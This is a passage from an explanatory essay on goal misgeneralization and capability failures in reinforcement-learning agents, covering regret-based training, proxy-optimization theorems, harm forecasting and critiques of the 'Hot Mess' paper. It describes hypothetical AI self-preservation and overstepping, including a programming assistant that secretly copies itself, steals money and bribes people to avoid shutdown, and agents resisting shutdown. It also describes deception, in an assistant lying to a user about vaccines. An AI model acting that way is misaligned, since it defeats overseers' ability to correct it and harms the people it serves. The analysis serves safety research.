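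A remedy can work without showing exactly which failure the agent had. Moving the coin during training gives the CoinRun agent a reason to seek coins, but also practice in recognising them away from the wall. This would therefore fix the agent whether it had the wrong goal or simply didn't recognise moved coins.

### How much variation is enough?

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomising just 2% of the levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly improved goal generalization, and randomising more improved it further. The improvement came from variety that separated the coin from the end of the level.

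Their maze agents needed a larger change, relying on location until the region that could contain the cheese was quite large. But the two experiments measure different things. In CoinRun, the coin was seldom moved, but when it was, it could be anywhere the agent could reach. In the maze, a medium-sized region puts the cheese outside the exact corner in most levels, but never far from it. An agent can do well in those levels by going to the corner and then looking for the cheese. Agents may therefore learn less from many small displacements than from a few large ones.

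### When ordinary training can leave the proxy in place

As the first theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed, a proxy can survive ordinary training, which aims for the highest average reward over a fixed mix of levels, if few levels contradict it. The full theorem also gives the size of the resulting loss, and it uses four numbers:

- α is the share of distinguishing levels in training.
- ε is how far below the best possible average score training may stop.
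- β is the share of distinguishing levels in the new environment.
- C is the loss on the intended goal that makes a level count as distinguishing.

Scores run from 0 to 1. If α is at most ε, at least one policy counts as nearly optimal in training, pursues the proxy perfectly in the new environment, and falls short of the best possible score there by more than β · C.

For example, suppose an agent trains on 10,000 solvable mazes, with the cheese away from the corner in 100 of them, and training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average of 1. Then α and ε are both 0.01. An agent that always goes to the corner and never meets the cheese on the way averages 0.99, which is just good enough for training to stop.

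In the new environment, the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of mazes. The same agent now averages 0.10 points, while an agent that goes to the cheese still averages 1. The error now lowers the average score by 0.90 points, compared with 0.01 in training.

If 2% of the training mazes had been distinguishing, the corner-seeking agent would have averaged 0.98, and training would have continued. But an agent that found the cheese in half of the distinguishing mazes and went to the corner in the other half would have averaged 0.99. Crossing the theorem's threshold therefore rules out an agent that always pursues the proxy, but not one that pursues it only some of the time.

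Longer training should help, because it brings the agent closer to the optimum and so reduces ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese on a Dish, a game in which the cheese lies on a dish in ordinary levels and apart from it in distinguishing ones. When 0.1% of the training levels were distinguishing, ordinary training gradually stopped producing misgeneralization after 200 million steps. When the share was smaller, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training prevented misgeneralization less well than 200 million steps of most of the regret-based methods described below.

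### Training against the worst case

The alternative that they propose is to minimise the agent's worst-case regret. In a level θ, the regret of a policy π is the best possible score minus the score that π achieves:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the expected score, and the maximum is over all policies π′. In the example, the corner-seeking agent has a regret of 0 in 9,900 mazes and 1 in the other 100, so its average regret in training is only 0.01.

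In minimax regret training, a policy is scored by its average regret on the mix of levels where that average is highest. An adversary program searches for this mix, and the agent then trains on it. For the corner-seeking agent, the adversary would select only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the agent's regret would be 1.

An agent that goes to the cheese in every maze has no regret, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. If training stops within 0.01 of this, the agent's average regret is at most 0.01 in every mix that the adversary could choose. The new environment's mix is one of these, so the agent must average at least 0.99 there instead of 0.10.

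The second theorem generalises this argument. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also has an average score within ε of the best possible in the new environment. This holds no matter how rare the distinguishing levels were in the original training mix, and even if designers don't know what the proxy is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy whose score is within ε of the best possible in every mix has worst-case regret within ε of the lowest possible.

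The second theorem applies regardless of what causes the regret. An agent that stands still on a white background also has high regret, so minimax regret training could fix a distractor failure, but only if the adversary can choose the background and not just move the cheese. The experiments tested only goal misgeneralization, because the agents received grids of yes-or-no entries with no background.

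The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot see everything that matters. Suppose some levels hide the cheese behind one of two identical doors, and the agent can open only one. The best policy for either version scores 1, but an agent that has to guess averages 0.5. The lowest worst-case regret is then 0.5, so reducing a smaller regret in other levels does not improve the training objective. In mazes where the cheese is visible, the theorem guarantees only a score within 0.51 of the best, if ε is still 0.01. A refined rule that keeps reducing regret in the other levels could address this.

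An adversary that minimised the agent's score, instead of maximising its regret, would do worse because it could choose mazes in which walls cut off the cheese. Every agent scores 0 in these mazes, and none can learn anything from them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the adversary's collection with most training mixes, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. The resulting agents performed poorly even in ordinary levels. An adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing unsolvable mazes, because no policy could do better in them and the regret is therefore zero.

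### How well regret-based training worked

Because a practical adversary cannot search every mix of levels, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximate methods. In prioritized level replay, the adversary samples levels from the usual training mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps the 4,096 levels with the highest estimates. The agent trains on levels drawn from this set. The second method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to these levels and keeps the edited versions with high regret. In the main experiments, the edits could copy and vary a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

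Both methods require the best possible score in a level. One way to get this score was to estimate it as the highest score the agent had achieved there. The other was to calculate it exactly using shortest paths, which is feasible only because the games are simple.

The experiments used the cheese maze, Keys and Chests, and Cheese on a Dish, and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinarily trained agents misgeneralized until the share reached about 10% in the cheese maze and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish.

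In the cheese maze, every regret-based method prevented misgeneralization when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, and some did so at smaller shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every share tested, including one distinguishing level in 100,000. In the two cheese games, a regret-based run took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for ordinary training, because the adversary needs extra trials to estimate regret.

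The theorem's guarantee did not fully hold for these approximate methods. The less advanced methods still produced misgeneralizing agents when distinguishing levels were rare enough, and some agents missed the cheese only in particular parts of the maze. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

The estimate probably failed there because distinguishing levels have few chests, so an agent rarely scores high by chance. Suppose an agent could open three chests in such a level but has never opened more than one, and now averages one. The method takes 1 as the best possible score and estimates a regret of 0, although the true regret is about 2. In an ordinary level, the same agent might have opened three chests once and now average 2.5, for an estimated regret of 0.5. The adversary would then choose the ordinary level, and training would not correct the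 agent's tendency to pursue keys too much.

Regret-based training can also fail if the adversary has no distinguishing levels to find. Prioritized level replay can only reuse levels from the training mix, so it could not help when that mix contained no distinguishing levels. ACCEL succeeded in that case only when the researchers allowed edits that created them, such as moving the cheese. Designers don't have to name the proxy, but they must let the adversary vary whatever separates it from the intended goal.

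Changing the agent's observations can also help prevent goal misgeneralization. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, six input channels marked the dish and one marked the cheese. When only one channel marked the dish, all the methods, including ordinary training, were somewhat robust even with few distinguishing levels. Extra channels marking the dish made ordinary training much more likely to produce misgeneralization but hardly affected the regret-based methods. Using fewer channels resembles hiding a distractor, but it works by making the proxy less conspicuous.

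### What if the reward is wrong in rare levels?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that once designers have identified distinguishing levels, they can train the agent on them, and that the reward in those levels favours the intended goal. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

An adversary could make such an error more harmful. Suppose that in one level out of 10,000, a programming mistake gives a point for touching a wall and nothing for reaching the cheese. An agent that goes to the cheese appears to have a regret of 1 there. Ordinary training would rarely encounter this level, but the adversary would select it again and again, training the agent to touch the wall. A method that finds rare levels in which the agent is wrong may also find those in which the reward is wrong.

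Armstrong and colleagues' method for CoinRun needs no reward from the new levels. Their agent inferred its two candidate rewards from its training data and from images of its first 50 steps in 50 levels with moved coins. When no person chose between the candidates, the agent trained on their average and collected 65% of the coins. That was more than the standard agent collected, but less than their agent collected when a person chose.

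This method needs examples of the rare levels and, for the better result, a person who can recognise the intended goal, but it does not need a correct reward in those levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so others cannot easily tell when its candidates would include the right one.

### When greater competence makes things worse

As Mikulik's two axes suggest, making an agent more capable can do harm if its goal is wrong. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that when an agent plans with two learned models, improving one of them can reduce capability failures but increase goal misgeneralization.

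A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a reward model predicts how much reward a state will bring. PlaNet, an agent that uses both models, generates many sequences of actions, predicts the states each one would lead to, and adds up the predicted rewards. It then adjusts its plans to be more like the sequences with the highest totals.

Suppose the cheese and the corner are each ten steps away, in different directions. The transition model predicts each step correctly 80% of the time, and any mistake ruins the plan. The agent then reaches its chosen destination in 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of attempts. If the model improves to 99% accuracy per step, the success rate rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

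Better planning doesn't correct the reward model, but it makes the agent reach the destination the model favours far more often. This helps if the model correctly favours the cheese. If the model instead favours the corner because the cheese was always there in training, the agent reaches the empty corner more often, and its score could fall in a game that penalises wrong destinations.

Ngo and colleagues argue for this but don't show it experimentally. The VIGOR experiments fit the first half of the argument, since steadier predictions helped that agent cope with distractors. The sphere agent's large penalties illustrate the second half. Neither experiment tested what happens when an agent with a wrong goal gets a better transition model.

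The argument also suggests a diagnostic test for agents with separate transition and reward models. An experimenter could replace the transition model with a perfect simulator and keep the reward model unchanged. If the agent then reached the cheese, faulty predictions were the problem. If it went more reliably to the corner, the reward model would be the likely cause.

### Can one remedy reduce both failures?

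Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, claims that a single intervention reduces both capability and goal misgeneralization. The supporting experiments also appear in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024).

They study planning agents with a generator, a learned model that proposes future states, called targets. Some agents aim for these targets, while others use them to simulate experience for training. The generator sometimes proposes impossible targets. In their test game, an agent must cross a grid with deadly lava, pick up a sword and a shield, and then defeat a monster. The generator may propose a grid with no agent, which can never occur, or a state in which the agent lacks a sword that it has already picked up and cannot drop. An agent that wrongly treats such a state as reachable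 may base its whole plan on it.

The remedy is an evaluator, a separate network that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a target. It learns from a simple rule:

D(current state, target) ← 1 + D(next state, target)

The evaluator estimates D, the number of steps the agent needs to reach a target. D is 0 once the agent reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends elsewhere. If the target is reachable, the estimates settle near the true number of steps. If the target is impossible to reach, D never becomes 0, so repeated updates raise the estimate until the evaluator rejects the target. The evaluator has to train on impossible targets as well as reachable ones, so a quarter of its training examples use targets from the generator and another quarter use states from other episodes of the same task.

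Zhao and colleagues trained agents on 50 versions of the game and tested them on new ones, with 20 training seeds. In an agent called Skipper, about 3% of the proposed targets could never occur and about 5% were unreachable from the agent's current state. Adding the evaluator made Skipper choose impossible targets less often and perform better in the new versions. It also helped LEAP, an agent that plans a chain of targets and can fail if even one is impossible.

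Zhao gives two reasons why this should reduce both failures. First, judging a target requires understanding what the agent can reach and how, which is part of the agent's capability. Second, an agent that judges targets better is less likely to favour problematic ones, which the thesis equates with reducing goal misgeneralization.

The second reason is that the evaluator rejects targets the agent cannot reach, but the proxies in CoinRun and the cheese maze are easy to reach. Suppose a planner assigns a value of 1 to the corner and 0.2 to the cheese, and both are six steps away. A perfect evaluator would accept both targets, and the planner would still choose the corner, because the evaluator corrects the estimated distance to a target but not the value the planner assigns to it.

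Pursuing an impossible target also fits poorly with Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires the agent to perform some other task well, because no agent can reach an impossible state. The measured improvements are therefore better evidence that the evaluator reduces capability failures than that it reduces goal misgeneralization. Zhao acknowledges that the work was not based on the distinction between the two failures, and the experiments included no proxy that correlated with reward in training but not later.

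The results are therefore compatible with the argument by Ngo and colleagues. Knowing which states are reachable is part of a good model of the world, and it helps an agent whose goal is right. To test whether this knowledge also corrects a wrong goal, an experimenter could place the monster beside a conspicuous statue in every training level and separate them after training. If the agent had learned to seek the statue, the evaluator would have no basis for rejecting it as a target, and might help the agent reach it more often.

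## What does each failure imply for forecasts of harm?

An agent with a wrong goal reaches that goal more often when it plans better. How much harm this causes depends on what the goal is, what the agent can affect, and how soon someone stops it.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization might be the more dangerous failure. A competent agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an agent that has lost its competence can only cause accidents. Mikulik adds that a sufficiently capable agent might hinder people's attempts to shut it down.

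Some kinds of damage take many correct steps, which is one reason to accept this argument. Suppose an agent can do serious damage only through a particular sequence of 20 actions, with four options at each step. An agent acting at random completes the sequence about once in a trillion attempts, because 4²⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. A competent agent whose goal requires that sequence completes it almost every time. This reasoning doesn't apply to damage that a single mistake, such as failing to brake, can cause.

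Resistance to shutdown would also require competence. An agent usually achieves less of its goal if people switch it off, so an agent that understands this has a reason to prevent shutdown. The game agents lack this competence. The CoinRun agent, for example, has no information about its operators and no action that could affect them.

*Goal Misgeneralization* extends the argument to an imaginary programming assistant. The assistant proposes changes to people's software, and training rewards the changes they prefer. It learns the goal of getting people to click the "merge" button, which accepts a change. For a long time, the best way to do this is to write good code. Later it learns that its overseers would shut it down for bad behaviour, so it secretly copies itself to other computers, steals money and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues consider this particular story quite implausible,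 but in 2022 they knew of no concrete technical reason that ruled out such a catastrophe.

### How ignoring one thing can cause unlimited loss

Langosco and colleagues cite a theorem from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) for the claim about arbitrarily bad states. The paper describes the world by a list of attributes that a person values. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy goal that includes only some of the attributes.

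In the paper's main example, the designers of a recommendation system value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They tell the system to increase only revenue and engagement quality. Overall value rises at first, then falls as the system sacrifices diversity and well-being.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a smaller example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true value of the world is x + y, and resources impose the limit

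2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Suppose the world starts with 3 units of each, for a true value of 6. A robot that pursues only happiness pushes beauty down as far as it can go, because this frees resources for happiness. Neth assumes that beauty cannot fall below 0. The other rows of the table use the same formula with lower limits:

| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness at the end | True value at the end |
|---|---|---|
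| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Going from −10 to −100 destroys 90 units of beauty and adds less than a thousandth of a unit of happiness. The robot makes this trade because beauty has no weight in its goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers any fixed proxy that omits at least one attribute. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the robot eventually drives the true value to or below any given level. The theorem assumes that more of every attribute is better, that the robot keeps going until its proxy is as high as possible, and that going too far in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state.

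Neth raises two objections. First, the theorem depends heavily on its proviso about how far an attribute can fall. If the world in his example starts with 2 units of each attribute and beauty cannot fall below 0, the robot raises the true value from 4 to 4.25, so pursuing the proxy is better than doing nothing. Second, the theorem's assumptions exclude any measure of value with a lower bound, but a proxy can plainly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

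He proposes instead the condition that some attribute the proxy ignores is above its minimum today, and that reducing it to the minimum would make the world worse than it is now, whatever happened to the other attributes. Under this condition, fully pursuing the proxy makes the world worse than it is today, though not necessarily arbitrarily bad. Neither result can be used to estimate how long the decline takes.

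In both papers, the robot pursues a proxy that someone gave it, whereas in goal misgeneralization the agent learns its own. The proxy's origin doesn't affect the mathematics, but its form does. An agent whose goal is to reach the right-hand end of the level has no use for further resources once it gets there. A goal of collecting keys is closer to the theorem's assumptions, because another key is always better, but the game soon runs out of keys.

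A learned goal of this kind can still go badly wrong even if its error looks small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses agents that value a means, such as a key, for its own sake. For illustration, suppose that reaching the true goal earns the agent 100 points, after which it must wait 1,000 steps before trying again, and that its learned goal also awards 5 points for every step it spends at the means. Pursuing the true goal earns about 0.1 points per step, while staying at the means earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever and never achieves what its designers wanted, although the mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the true one.

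People can limit the loss by correcting the system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that value can keep rising if the person regularly updates the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most. This requires a robot that doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than the person can react, or interfere with the updates. Neth considers a simpler policy of stopping the system whenever things get worse, which works only if people notice the decline and the system lets them switch it off. He mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, but says it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

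### When breaking down is dangerous

An agent loses nothing by standing still in the sphere game, but a car that fails to respond to an obstacle can kill someone. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The Board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and also faulted Uber's safety procedures.

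The crash shows that faulty perception can kill without any wrong goal, although the car was not an agent trained by reinforcement learning and the Board did not attribute the error to a distractor. A person had only a few seconds to step in, much less time than people would usually have to notice that a stationary robot has stopped working.

### When a wrong goal does little harm

Gopher's needless question about the value of 6 wastes a few seconds of its user's time. The agent in Keys and Chests loses some time collecting spare keys, but it still opens chests. Neither goal gives the system a reason to do anything drastic.

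A mild goal can become harmful when something stands in its way. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a hypothetical assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's meetings with friends in restaurants, as she then preferred. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. If the assistant booked a restaurant anyway, she could cancel. In the example, however, it persuades her to go by telling her that vaccinated people cannot catch the virus. The goal is the same either way, but the ability to persuade people gives the assistant a more dangerous way to pursue it.

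### A scale for catastrophe

Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible policy, so it does not distinguish damage from missed benefits. An agent that does some good but could have done more has regret, and so does an agent that destroys a city. Comparing an agent with the worst possible policy is not much better, because that policy represents a malicious agent, and an agent can have a misgeneralized goal without being malicious.

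*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two other reference points. Baseline value is the value people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is the value they can expect from a sequence of world states (a trajectory) that is unrelated to what they want. Formally, the trajectory is drawn from the simplest probability distribution that is independent of the true reward, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

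They illustrate this with Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city. In the baseline, the player continues without the agent and the city keeps improving. An unrelated trajectory might destroy the city by filling a billion cells with random blocks or air. If the player has a phobia of spiders, a malicious agent could do even worse by building a city of giant spiders.

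If V is the agent's performance, V∅ the baseline value and V⊥ the orthogonal value, performance is catastrophic to degree η when

V ≤ η · V⊥ + (1 − η) · V∅.

The largest η between 0 and 1 that satisfies this condition is the share of the distance from baseline to orthogonal value that the agent has covered. It is barely above 0 for a robot that knocks over a vase and 1 for an agent that undoes everything people have built up.

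Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a 48-by-48 grid in which each square stands for a state of the world. Rewards are highest around one square and lowest around another. People have already moved the world close to the best square and, without an agent, would keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from people's further improvements. The orthogonal value is 0.

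In this grid, a deployed agent takes over control from people. If it breaks and never moves, it destroys nothing but blocks all further progress. It keeps the 4.1 but forfeits the 3.7, so its degree of catastrophe is 3.7/7.8, or 0.47. If people noticed at once and took back control, the degree would be close to 0.

Now suppose the agent competently heads for a fixed square unrelated to what people want. It leaves the good region, and the average reward at its destination is 0, so its degree is above 0.47. The faster it arrives, the closer the degree gets to 1.

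The ranking can change in other environments. Marklund and colleagues expect an agent that presses buttons at random in Minecraft to do almost no damage, which puts it just below the baseline. They also point out that random actions could radically change some environments, where a broken agent might end up near orthogonal value.

A misgeneralized goal is seldom completely unrelated to what people want, because it led to good behaviour in training. An agent that pursues it may therefore preserve much of what people value. Marklund and colleagues first defined their lower reference point as what a maximally competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, but they abandoned this definition because what such an agent achieves depends on the environment. How close a particular wrong goal comes to orthogonal value therefore has to be determined case by case.

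The scale fits the game experiments poorly because their environments contain nothing people have built that an agent could destroy. A CoinRun agent that misses the coin leaves the world no worse than it was. The sphere agent's penalties make it score lower than an idle agent, but they don't represent damage to anything like a city.

### Working out expected harm

Marklund and colleagues define performance as an average over what the designer is uncertain about, so a guaranteed loss of 1% of the distance to orthogonal value counts the same as a 1% chance of losing all of it. A forecast that uses such averages needs to combine the probability of each failure with the harm it does.

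The following table uses invented numbers for the chance that an agent fails in a given year, the harm it then does per day (in arbitrary units), and the number of days until people stop it. Expected harm is the product of the three.

| Invented case | Chance | Harm per day | Days until stopped | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown where standing still is safe | 5% | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Breakdown where standing still is dangerous | 5% | 1,000 | 1 | 50 |
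| Harmless wrong goal | 0.1% | 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Harmful wrong goal | 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Harmful wrong goal, agent resists correction | 0.1% | 10 | 3,650 | 36.5 |

A breakdown is 50 times as likely as a wrong goal here, so the wrong goal accounts for most of the expected harm only if it causes more than 50 times as much harm when it occurs. The harmful wrong goal causes 1,000 units of harm, compared with 1 for a safe breakdown, so its expected harm is 20 times as large. Most of the difference in harm per failure comes from how long the failure lasts. The agent with the wrong goal does ten times as much harm per day but continues for a hundred times as long, because it looks competent and people take longer to notice that something is wrong.

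Where it is dangerous for an agent to stand still, the conclusion reverses, and a breakdown accounts for more expected harm than a wrong goal does, even one that people fail to correct for ten years.

The share of wrong goals that are harmful also matters. Suppose 4% of wrong goals are harmful, the rest are harmless, and people can correct the harmful ones after 100 days. Goal misgeneralization then has an expected harm of about 0.05, the same as safe breakdowns. Someone who believes most misgeneralized goals resemble Gopher's needless questions can therefore reasonably worry more about ordinary breakdowns.

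### Do capability failures fade as systems improve?

In a comment on Mikulik's note, a reader suggested that capability failures might go away with scale while alignment failures get worse. If so, a forecaster who considers capability failures more harmful today should still expect alignment failures to cause most of the harm later.

The game experiments partly support this. With enough training levels, CoinRun agents learn to cross almost any new level, so they can also run past a coin competently. But better training methods have not eliminated capability failures, since recent visual agents still fail when the background changes.

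Goal failures don't always get worse. The tree-chopping agent eventually learned to spare its trees because it experienced the consequences of its mistake. However long a CoinRun agent trains, it won't experience such consequences if the coin is always at the end of the level. In 2022, Shah and colleagues listed the effect of scale on goal misgeneralization as a question for future work.

Evidence from language models seems at first to contradict the reader's prediction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being "a hot mess" that serves no goal at all. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

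error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16. Both have a mean squared error of 16, but the first model's errors are systematic and the second's are inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues measure inconsistency as the share of error that comes from variance. For multiple-choice questions, they use a version of this measure that works with probabilities.

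They tested several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from inconsistency. Even among attempts at the same question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate.

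The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed the same or fell as size increased, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a function step by step. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, as if they learned the right target before learning to pursue it reliably.

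Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics doubt that the experiments can support this. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) points out that the experiments measure the share of error that is inconsistent, not the amount. For example, if a larger model reduces systematic error from 8 to 1 and inconsistent error from 2 to 1, the inconsistent share rises from 20% to 50% even though both kinds of error fell. RobertM also reads most of the results on model size as showing that larger models were as consistent as smaller ones or more so.

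*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of reasoning length, which is that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The questions would then make longer attempts vary more, whichever model answered them. Another objection, from *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, is that the measure combines at least three kinds of inconsistency with different causes and remedies.

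One of the researchers behind *The Hot Mess of AI* replied to RobertM that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they measured and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. A later version of the paper calls the measure "error-incoherence".

The main difficulty is that consistency doesn't distinguish these two failures. The corridor agent's error is perfectly consistent, since it stands still every time the background is white, but it is a capability failure. RobertM makes the same point with a broken model that always gives the same answer. An agent with a misgeneralized goal can also look inconsistent if it pursues the corner in some mazes and the cheese in others.

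One commenter defended the measure's relevance by citing the CoinRun agent, which errs consistently because it competently pursues the wrong thing. The commenter argued that if skills generally carry over to new situations better than goals do, failures should usually be consistent, so inconsistent failures are some evidence against that view. This is reasonable, but the failures are weak evidence about goal misgeneralization in particular, because the tests did not deliberately separate an intended goal from a proxy that had matched it in training, as moving the coin does.

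Hägele and colleagues expect something different from what a reader would conclude from Mikulik's note. They divide bias into departures from the training objective, which would include goal misgeneralization, and mistakes in the objective itself. They worry that, as more capable models reduce both variance and departures from the objective, mistakes in the objective would come to dominate in settings where it is badly specified. On that view, goal misgeneralization shrinks with scale and specification gaming becomes the larger concern. They did not test this prediction in their experiments, because they believe the objectives in their tasks had no important mistakes.

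### How often does each failure happen?

The game experiments show that goal misgeneralization can happen. It happens because two goals can fit the same training, which is not specific to games. But the experiments provide little information about how often it happens in practice, because most experimenters chose a change they expected to cause the failure.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge this about their own examples. They designed three of the five to produce goal misgeneralization and describe the other two, the sphere agent and InstructGPT, as found "in the wild". InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to shoplift. This failure is hard to classify. The model may have learned to give informative answers to any question because most of its training questions were harmless. However, OpenAI had told the people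 who rated its answers during training to put helpfulness first. If they therefore preferred harmful answers, the reward itself favored those answers, and the failure isn't goal misgeneralization.

Shah and colleagues proposed a more systematic approach in 2022. Some features of a training environment never change, such as the position of the coin, and they suggested estimating what fraction of these features cause goal misgeneralization when varied at test time. KAGE-Bench does something similar for visual features, but it measures how well agents perform, not which goal they pursue.

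Suppose an experimenter picks 50 fixed features at random, varies each one and finds goal misgeneralization in 5 cases. The estimated rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%. A forecaster would also need to know how likely each feature is to change in real use and how harmful the resulting goal would be. The list of features is open-ended, and some are beyond any experimenter's control. Shah and colleagues mention the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in developed countries.

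Rare training outcomes make forecasts of harm more uncertain. A method that predicts a typical agent's goal from its training history can miss exceptions, such as the one agent out of 512 that preferred a gem to the line it had trained on.

Failures may also not be independent. Thousands of copies of one agent share the same weights, so a new background or situation can affect all of them at once. Shah and colleagues describe how failures could spread in a world with many powerful AI systems. A feature that was fixed during training changes, a few systems fail, and their failures make the world even less like the one the other systems trained on, so more of them fail. Testing each system separately would underestimate that risk.
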